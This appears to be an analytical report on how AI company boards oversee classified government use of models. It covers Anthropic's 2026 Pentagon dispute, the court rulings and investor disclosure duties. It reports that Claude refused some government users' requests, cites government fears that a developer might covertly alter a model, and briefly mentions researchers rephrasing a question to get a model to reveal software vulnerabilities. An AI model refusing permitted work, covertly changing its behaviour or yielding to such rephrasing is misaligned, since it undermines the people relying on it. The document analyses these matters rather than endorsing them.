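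Contractors must inspect their own security programs at least once a year, and the senior management official must certify in writing that the other key managers have heard the results. The company could present this report at the meeting where it shares those results, although the inspection covers the protection of secrets rather than how a customer uses a model.

A committee whose members hold security clearances would hear the details behind the counts and report its conclusions to the full board. It should have at least two members independent of management and its own cleared lawyer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, the powerful models that developers use only internally. It proposes one body to oversee decisions about these models and a separate team to supervise their use. A similar division would suit classified work, because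 directors who meet a few times a year cannot review flagged prompts themselves.

The committee's main weakness is that the customer largely decides who can sit on it and what members can see. An agency could delay a skeptical director's clearance or refuse to brief her on a disputed program. Members may also become reluctant to risk their access by objecting. Fixed terms would help a little, though each replacement would need a new clearance.

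A cleared employee who suspects a breach should be able to reach the committee without going through the sales team or the chief executive. The company could require that the security officer and a cleared lawyer hear the employee within a day, and that the committee's chair be told within three days. An ordinary reporting hotline should ask only for a name and a request to meet, because typing classified details into it would be a security breach.

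If the company does nothing, the employee still has lawful routes through government. Agencies run hotlines for security problems on contracts, and federal law lets contractor staff take urgent concerns about intelligence work to an inspector general, who can inform Congress. Both routes may bypass the board. The system also relies on somebody deciding to speak. An engineer who works every day with a military unit may share its view of the mission and may fear losing the clearance their career depends on.

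Escalation should not require commanders to wait for the company. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to a red line. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, commanders would object to making such a call during an operation. Companies should settle exceptions beforehand and review suspected breaches afterward.

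An independent audit firm with cleared staff could inspect the logs, compare them with the contract, and give the board an unclassified opinion. This would address the main weakness of the counts, which is that only management has checked them. A cleared developer can sponsor the firm for a facility clearance itself, but the firm's access must still serve a government requirement, and an audit that only the developer's directors want may not qualify. The agency could solve this by writing the audit into the contract.

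Clearance also takes time; Anthropic's vetting took 18 months. If the developer has no right to the logs, it cannot give its auditor that right. A government inspector general would have much better access, but works for the government and has no duty to report to the company's board.

**A right to suspend.** The first four parts only produce information, and the company also needs a way to act on it. The contract should let the cleared committee demand that the customer pause a disputed use. Trump's June 2026 memorandum gives agencies a strong reason to refuse such a term. It also places accountability for AI use within the military chain of command rather than with an outside regulator, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

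Technical control matters as much as the wording. OpenAI could presumably stop serving a model that it runs from the cloud, whereas Anthropic could not shut down Claude Gov after handing it over. A company in Anthropic's position still has some influence because the customer will eventually want a newer model, but withholding that model is slow and does nothing about misuse of the old one. The company should test any right it has to stop a model, using a system that no operation depends on, because an untested stop may fail when the board needs it.

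### Do the White House accord's audits reach classified work?

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and SpaceX (xAI's owner) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the voluntary accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

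In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee meeting by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells this kind of assessment, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the question is a good one.

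The accord covers models during training and deployment, so it extends to classified deployments. But none of its published commitments gives an auditor a clearance, need-to-know or access to a customer's logs. An auditor could probably examine how a company trained and tested its government model before delivery, if that work was unclassified, and then lose sight of the model when the company does.

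A larger limitation is what the audits cover. The accord's controls address what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and models that break into systems without permission. They do not appear to address a customer that deliberately uses a properly working model for something the company prohibits, so an auditor could confirm that every control works without checking whether an agency had used the model to track Americans.

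The accord has another gap because Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection, four of the eight companies on the Pentagon's May list for classified networks, did not sign it. If a signatory's model runs in one of their classified clouds, the logs may belong to a company that has not promised an audit.

The government officials who oversee the accord are well placed to help auditors get clearances. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies, and Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a vice chair. But they also represent the customers whose conduct such an audit would examine, so a board should not assume that they will offer to help.

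Directors can make the audits more useful by giving the auditor broad instructions that cover the government versions of each model, the register of exceptions to the usage policy, and a test of the escalation route. Boards should also check who sits on the new committee. At a company such as Meta, where Zuckerberg is both chair and chief executive, the director most likely to need a clearance cannot be an independent member. The committee that receives the auditor's reports might then have no member cleared to receive a classified one.

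### Qwest and the executive who held the secret

A board may learn little when its chief executive deals with an intelligence agency in secret, as a dispute at the telephone company Qwest illustrates. Joseph Nacchio, who was both chairman and chief executive, met NSA officials on February 27, 2001. According to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*, he later alleged that the agency asked him at that meeting for customers' calling records, that he refused, and that it retaliated by denying Qwest contracts.

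The story emerged because the Department of Justice charged Nacchio with insider trading. It accused him of selling stock in 2001 when he knew, and investors did not, that Qwest was unlikely to meet its earnings targets. His lawyers answered that classified information had made him optimistic about the company, CBS News reported. In July 2001, the NSA gave other companies a contract he had believed Qwest would win. In 2007, a jury convicted him on 19 counts covering $52 million of stock sales.

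The evidence that Qwest refused the NSA's proposal is stronger than the evidence that the government retaliated. LawFuel, citing Nacchio's filings, reports that Qwest's lawyers considered the proposal illegal. emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007), a commentator's reading of the documents, found no apparent dispute that the agency had asked for something Qwest judged unlawful, though the government had blacked out many of the references. The same commentator could not tell whether Qwest lost the business because it refused. According to a newspaper report in Infowarrior's *Documents*, the judge did not allow the retaliation argument, so the jury never heard it. Prosecutors said they were also ready to challenge Nacchio's claims about classified contracts.

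These accounts do not establish what Qwest's other directors knew. The company's lawyers had also considered the request, so the board could in principle have learned of it from someone other than Nacchio. Today's clearance rules would not have guaranteed the board a second source, because they require clearances for the chair and the senior management official, and Nacchio held both positions. A company with that structure should ask the government to clear a lead independent director as well.

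Directors without clearances could still have asked how much of the earnings forecast depended on contracts they were not allowed to examine, and insisted that someone other than Nacchio confirm that part. They could also have barred any executive from selling shares while relying on secret information that no one else on the board could check. Without these safeguards, an executive can justify almost any forecast by citing a contract he is forbidden to describe.

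The NSA had to approach Qwest because the company held the records. An agency with a model on its own classified network doesn't need to ask the developer before putting it to a new use, so the developer's executives may never face a decision like Nacchio's. The nearest equivalent is when one of the company's safeguards blocks something and the customer asks to have it loosened. On a classified system, that request should go to the cleared committee before anyone at the company agrees to it, even if the customer presents it as a routine technical adjustment.

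## Government pressure and the Anthropic dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon took place largely in public, on social media and in two federal courts, whereas Qwest's dispute with the NSA became public only because prosecutors charged its chief executive. In one week of February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to supply its models, then moved to exclude the company from defense work through supply-chain-risk designations. These are formal government findings that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and they bar the supplier from the defense work that the law covers.

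### From the first talks to the deadline

The August 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contains the fullest public chronology of the dispute, drawn from the two sides' emails, sworn declarations and internal government documents. In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted an "all lawful uses" clause, and Anthropic refused to give up its two red lines on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

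Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He argued that AI had made new kinds of surveillance possible, which "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not reliable enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. A better model could remove the objection to autonomous weapons but would only strengthen the one to surveillance. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

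The emails stayed polite as the public argument grew. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. According to Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic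 supply Claude without the restrictions.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national defense orders ahead of other work. No court has decided whether the Act can make a developer supply a model on terms the developer has rejected, or train a new one. Willfully disobeying a valid order is a crime, and a company that complies has some legal protection from the consequences. An order would therefore have left Anthropic's directors to choose between complying and going to court.

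The administration chose the designation instead. The threat later hurt the administration's case, because it is hard to argue that a product endangers national security if the country needs it badly enough to seize it.

### The ban and the two designations

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate.

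About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google supply the Pentagon and own shares in Anthropic, so this order, taken literally, would have forced them to choose between the two. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order such a boycott.

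Civilian agencies acted at once. The federal personnel office blocked Claude that day, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

The formal justification came afterward. On March 2, Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk, and on March 3 Hegseth made two determinations under different statutes. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) states in its appeal brief that it did not receive one of the determinations until March 19, ten days after it sued.

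The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The district court dates this order March 5, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals opinion, dates it March 6.

Michael's memo said Anthropic's risk level rose in stages. First, Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law. According to Michael, it then sought a role in approving operations and used the talks for publicity. Finally, "during a time of active military operations", its leadership questioned a use of Claude that he considered clearly permitted. This last stage refers to an Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor, which Michael learned about indirectly.

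In the appeals court's view, the incident was a dispute over whether Anthropic's prohibitions covered an operation already under way, and it left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. The district court instead saw a single remark, after which nobody tried to stop Claude's use, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object.

A commander who hears secondhand that a supplier has doubts about a live operation has some reason to worry. The company could have avoided much of the damage if the executive had raised the question with one responsible officer, who could have asked the customer directly.

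### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Hegseth had used two laws. Both let the government exclude a supplier from certain technology contracts, and both require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They differ in other ways:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
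| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require advance notice | Advance notice and a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
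| Court that heard Anthropic's case | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Upheld (September 25, 2026) |

The older law also limits judicial review when the government restricts what it discloses about a designation. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, argued that Anthropic had several ways around this limit. The limit proved no obstacle, and the government filed its entire administrative record publicly.

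### The district court rules for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. Both sides later agreed that she could decide the case on the written record, according to Parloff, who covered the July hearing for Lawfare. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, such as ending the contract and switching suppliers.

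The government's explanation also changed during the lawsuit. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it had no access to deployed models, he wrote only about the risk from future updates. By the end, the government accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

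Lin found that this distrust came largely from Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. She cited Michael's own memo, which gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the company's risk level had risen. She also found that the government violated due process by punishing Anthropic before giving it notice and a chance to reply.

Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and found that several agencies had taken no final action that she could set aside. Her ruling also left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

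### The appeals court upholds the other designation

Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. On April 8, three appeals judges declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later sided with Anthropic, was on the panel, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

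At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's 2-1 decision of September 25, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it.

The majority concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The opinion quotes Amodei's statement that training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". This and the dispute over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as intended.

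Under this reasoning, a model that may decline a lawful task because its maker trained it to is a risk even without hidden sabotage. Lin had given little weight to one of these refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because it involved the commercial model.

The majority also rejected both constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. On free speech, it agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the harm.

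In the passage in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon had awarded it a contract and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. The majority added that angry language such as Hegseth's "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official's action is legal.

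Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion. She wrote that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Reason explains that she therefore did not need to reach the First Amendment question. The case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly reports that she placed Anthropic within the definition of a supply-chain risk.

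The courts disagree partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 4713 refers to "any person", which is broader than the other statute's "an adversary", so the Pentagon did not have to treat Anthropic as an enemy under § 4713. But both statutes use words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and Henderson gives those words more weight than the majority does.

Lin was judging Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott as well as a designation, while the appeals court reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion. That difference, rather than the different wording, helps explain their split over free speech. The majority's explanation fits the exclusion fairly well, since Hegseth had threatened it on February 24 unless Anthropic accepted the clause. It is much weaker on why agencies with no role in defense had to drop Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for unrelated work. Lin's finding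 of retaliation is more convincing on those broader measures.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

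Lin's ruling remained in effect alongside the later appeals decision. The Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own systems and from work contractors did for it, but other agencies could not rely on Trump's order to ban the company. Contractors could still use Claude for business unrelated to the Pentagon.

### Does a supplier's limit amount to a veto?

The Pentagon's position deserves more careful consideration than it got in the social media posts. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review. But he argued that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations", and that the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war.

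Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* makes a related point without taking the Pentagon's side. It calls it "reverse regulation" when companies set terms for their government clients. Such terms are common and legal, but the article argues for hesitation when they settle basic questions of privacy and national security.

A written limit can work like a veto even if the supplier never asks to approve an operation. Somebody has to decide whether a project counts as "mass surveillance", and if the supplier and customer disagree during a war, the customer may not have time to find a replacement. The Pentagon's slow move off Claude suggests that switching could take too long.

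Updates extend Anthropic's influence, because the Pentagon will want newer models and Anthropic decides how to train them. In court, the government said it feared that the company might "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its moral and policy views. Testing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a model may behave differently in situations the testers didn't think to try.

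These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, or to keep two so that it never depends on one, but they are weaker reasons for designating Anthropic in particular. Every frontier developer, including those that accept an "all lawful uses" clause, trains its own updates and could hide something in them. Anthropic had also stated its limits openly and offered to help with a transition, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do.

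The government's conduct also undercuts its claim that it was alarmed. A day after the designation, it was close to signing a new contract with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos. Officials who thought Anthropic might poison its models would have had little reason to want its next model.

Even so, directors at other companies have to plan around the appeals ruling. It lets the Pentagon exclude a company from its supply chains over a refusal the company considers an ordinary business decision, at least under § 4713 and unless a higher court disagrees. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the industry association CCIA, criticizes the decision for widening the definition of a supply-chain risk and adding to contractors' uncertainty.

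### How employees, investors and rivals responded

Many employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies also told the district court that the measures would "chill" professional debate about the technology's dangers, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the appeals court in their personal capacities. Much less is documented about Anthropic's own staff, although either decision would have affected them.

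Some investors supported Anthropic on principle, while others worried about the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Omidyar Network and Investor Advocates for Social Justice among the investors and investor groups that backed Anthropic in court. They describe themselves as guided by values, so their support is weak evidence of what the company's largest shareholders thought. Anthropic told the district court that some investors and more than a hundred business customers had raised concerns about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

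Four technology trade groups filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). Trade groups had told the district court that contracts had been canceled and partnerships frozen, and that some members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. Retired military leaders, former judges, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians also supported the company. Thayer's brief was the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court.

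The rival developers took the work, though OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms. The appeals opinion names no competing developer among those that filed briefs for Anthropic. A company can object through a trade group's brief without opposing an important customer under its own name, so the rivals' silence does not prove that they approved of the designation. But a board that refuses the Pentagon should not count on competitors to refuse too.

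### What is known about the board's part

The public record shows that Amodei, who is also a director, negotiated with the Pentagon and announced the refusal, but it does not show a board vote. The other directors may have approved the decision in private, or they may have given management authority over such decisions long before.

About two days passed between Hegseth's ultimatum and Amodei's statement, which gave Anthropic's board enough time for an emergency meeting but not for a careful study of the consequences. Directors would have needed an estimate of the possible losses, advice on the Defense Production Act, and a draft lawsuit ready before the meeting in Hegseth's office.

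The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders chose the board between them, so outside shareholders could not have installed directors more cooperative with the Pentagon before the deadline. This protected the company from pressure through its investors, but also left a small group to decide whether to risk billions of dollars of other people's money.

### Putting numbers on the refusal

The contract was a small part of what Anthropic had at stake. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic announced annual run-rate revenue of about $14 billion, so the contract would have accounted for at most about 0.7 percent of revenue.

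The designation put much more revenue at risk. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company prepared these estimates for a lawsuit, but the government did not rebut them.

Suppose a board faces the same choice and assumes that refusing will cost it the whole $200 million contract. The expected cost of refusing is then $200 million plus the chance of a designation multiplied by the extra loss it would cause. The probabilities and losses below are invented, apart from the middle row, which is one way to interpret "multiple billions":

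| Extra loss from a designation | 5% chance | 25% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $225 million | $325 million | $500 million |
| $3 billion | $350 million | $950 million | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | $700 million | $2.7 billion | $6.2 billion |

If a designation would cost $3 billion, the expected loss exceeds the $200 million contract once the probability of designation passes about 7 percent. A board that discussed only the contract would miss the larger exposure in most of these cases.

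Accepting the clause also has a cost, since some customers may leave and some researchers may quit. If the directors estimate that cost at $1 billion, refusing is cheaper in six of the nine cases, but at $300 million it is cheaper in only one. In that case, both the chance and the size of the loss from refusing are lowest.

By February 24, Hegseth had made the threat in person and set a deadline, so it was no longer realistic to assume a low probability that he would carry it out. At a 60 percent chance of a $3 billion loss, a board that cared only about money would accept the clause unless it expected doing so to cost more than $2 billion. The contract's small size therefore does not easily explain Anthropic's refusal. Its directors or executives must have thought the threat was weaker than it looked, expected help from the courts, or cared about something besides revenue.

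The prospect of court protection can change the directors' decision. If they see an even chance of a quick injunction that would prevent almost all the damage, the expected loss from designation falls from $3 billion to about $1.5 billion. At a 60 percent chance of designation, the expected cost of refusing is then $1.1 billion, close to the assumed $1 billion cost of accepting. Anthropic won an injunction within a month, but only against some of the measures.

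The calculation also assumes that accepting would have made the company safe, but Lin thought it might not have. The government told her that it feared hidden changes to Claude "regardless of" its contractual rights, and she took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment just by agreeing to the clause. If accepting would have cut the chance of a designation from 60 percent to 35 percent instead of to zero, only the 25-point difference would count against refusing. With a $3 billion loss, the extra cost of refusing would then be $950 million, slightly less than the $1 billion cost of accepting.

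Anthropic could lose business beyond what the designation legally covers. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Dropping a supplier can be simpler than proving that it plays no part in any Pentagon work. A board that counted only the customers a designation legally affects would probably underestimate the damage.

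Expected cost also doesn't show whether a company could survive a loss. A 5 percent chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $500 million, but the $10 billion loss could leave a company unable to pay for its computing. Directors may reasonably pay more to avoid a loss of that size. They should also count lost profit rather than lost revenue, since a company that serves fewer customers spends less on serving them.

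The table's largest omission is people outside the company. It has no figure for an American whose movements an agency tracks, or for a soldier whom a better model might have protected. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to consider such people, and they can't do it by adding another row in dollars. They also have to ask how much good a refusal would do. OpenAI was ready to supply the Pentagon within hours, so Anthropic's refusal could not keep the Pentagon from getting frontier AI, though the public argument pushed OpenAI to strengthen its surveillance clause.

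The sum also leaves out how the decision affects later disputes. If a company gives up a red line under threat of a designation, its customer learns that the threat works, and the company will have less to bargain with when the next demand arrives. Refusing and surviving may make later threats less frightening, but the company may also have lost the customer whose conduct it hoped to influence.

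## What companies must disclose about defense work

When Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it had to explain its dispute with the Pentagon to potential investors, who could lose money over it. US securities law requires publicly traded companies to publish certain facts about their business. It also makes directors personally liable for some misleading statements, which gives them a personal reason to check what the company tells the public about military work.

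### What a listed company has to report

A listed company has to disclose only the information that SEC rules require and any other facts that investors need to understand what it publishes. Most of these rules cover only material facts. Under the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

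Several disclosure rules can apply to defense work. A company must file any material contract it signed outside the ordinary course of business. Selling a model is ordinary business for an AI developer, so the developer must file a sales contract only in special cases, chiefly when its business depends substantially on the deal. It must also describe any material part of its business that the government could end by terminating contracts, any material lawsuit, and the main risks of buying its shares.

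A Pentagon contract can easily be too small to be financially material. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $17.0 billion according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The dispute over the contract was still material, because Anthropic expected the government's measures to cost it billions. Investors who search filings for military contracts may therefore learn more about contracts that went wrong than about those still in effect.

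### Directors' liability for a misleading prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public files a registration statement, which contains the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought those shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one the company needed to include. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. They can sue the company, the banks that sold the shares, everyone who signed the statement, and every director in office when it took effect.

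If a registration statement is false, the company has almost no defense. A director can avoid liability by proving that, after a reasonable investigation, they believed the statement and had good grounds to do so. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York held the directors of a bowling-alley builder liable for a misleading registration statement, including one who had joined the board about a month before the statement took effect and had relied on assurances from the company's officers.

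That precedent is uncomfortable for a director without a security clearance, who cannot read the classified records needed to check a statement about defense work. The director can still ask which cleared person checked the statement and what they examined. If nobody could check it, the company should rewrite it.

Damages for a false statement in a prospectus can be large. Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $80 and states in its prospectus that no agency uses its model to monitor Americans. If the price then falls to $50 on news that one does, the buyers could sue for up to $30 a share, or $3 billion. If the company proves that a general fall in technology stocks caused $10 of the drop, the claim shrinks to $2 billion. An exculpation clause in a Delaware charter does not protect the directors, because this liability comes from federal law. Outside directors who did not knowingly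 mislead anyone generally pay only for their own share of the fault, and insurance often covers that share.

Another federal rule, Rule 10b-5, covers misleading statements outside the prospectus, including blog posts and interviews that affect trading in the shares. Investors who sue under it must prove that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A company that never mentions its intelligence contracts may therefore run less legal risk than one that publishes only reassuring details about them. This gives lawyers a reason to recommend saying less, even though the public needs a developer to say more when its work is already secret.

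Warnings can also mislead if a company says something might happen when it already has. Alphabet learned in 2018 that a software flaw had exposed users' data on its Google+ social network, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed shareholders' claims over those reports to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

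### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its registration statement public on October 26, 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. It added that customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra contractual protections.

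Anthropic had sounded calmer in March, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left "the vast majority of our customers" unaffected because it applied only to work done directly under Pentagon contracts. That is compatible with the October statement, which concerned how customers might react rather than the designation's legal reach. But a prospectus that repeated only the March statement could have been a half-truth, given the losses Anthropic had described to the district court.

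Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. The company did not name President Trump, and it said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy. It wrote that its positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism from influential politicians. By writing "have attracted", the company disclosed that the risk had already materialized, which is important after the Google+ case.

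Some of the other political risks in the filing also had precedents. Anthropic cited the possible return of Commerce Department export controls. In June, Fortune (2026) described media reports that Amazon researchers had got Anthropic's Fable model to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. They took the finding to the White House, and the export control followed. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and sells competing models.

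Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to accept real losses for safety. If he is right, the filing has a significant weakness for anyone interested in the defense business. A buyer of the shares should know that the company might again risk far more than a contract is worth, as it did in February. Anthropic disclosed on the cover that its directors must balance shareholders' returns against other interests, but that general statement is much less informative than the February example.

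Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks in the October filing. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that the amended November filing may omit a more specific risk, that the government could try to take control of the board without taking the whole company. The Constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays just compensation. Taking all of Anthropic would cost about $1.4 trillion, the value at which the company hoped to list. The government could try to pay much less by taking only the trust's share and the founders' share, which together decide who sits on the board but carry no right to the company's profits.

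Porcaro accepts that a court might be skeptical, that the government would have to pay something, and that engineers could leave. The founders' share might also lose its votes if the government took it, since Anthropic designed the share to disappear once too few founders remain in the group that controls it. The scenario is speculative but still worth a board's attention, because Hegseth had already threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude on his terms.

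Anthropic's directors had a chance to correct omissions in its registration statement before becoming liable for them. When the company filed, it noted that the statement was not yet effective and that no shares could be sold until it was (Anthropic, 2026). Rijo reports that the company amended the statement to add third-quarter results and new text on AI safety.

### What Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX tell investors

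Alphabet and Microsoft are so large that few military contracts would be material to them. In annual reports published in 2024, both warned in general terms that unintended uses of their AI could harm human rights or privacy and damage the company's reputation. Microsoft also warned that some government customers can terminate contracts without cause. Investors cannot learn from these warnings which military customers use the companies' models or how much of that use the companies can see.

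In September 2025, Microsoft disabled services to an Israeli military unit because of how the unit had used Azure. If an investor would consider that important, Microsoft should not describe misuse by a military customer as only a possibility in its disclosures.

SpaceX depends on the government much more heavily than Anthropic does. It discussed the importance of strong relationships in the filing for its share sale, according to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026). SpaceX investors mainly have to worry that the company will lose the government's goodwill, which Anthropic has already lost, leaving its investors to estimate the financial damage. Investors may also learn something from a warning about keeping the government happy about how firmly the board would defend a limit on military use, though SpaceX would have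 reason to include such a warning even if it sold no AI.

### The secrecy exemptions

Three sets of rules let a company withhold some information about its government work from the public, but none of them permits false statements to investors.

| Rule | What it covers | Who can invoke it | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules 0-6 and 171 | Classified information in SEC filings | The agency that classifies the information; the company must consult it before filing | The duty to report unclassified facts accurately |
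| Section 13(b)(3) | Accounting records and internal accounting controls | The head of a national security agency, in a written directive under presidential authority | Reports to investors and liability for misleading them |
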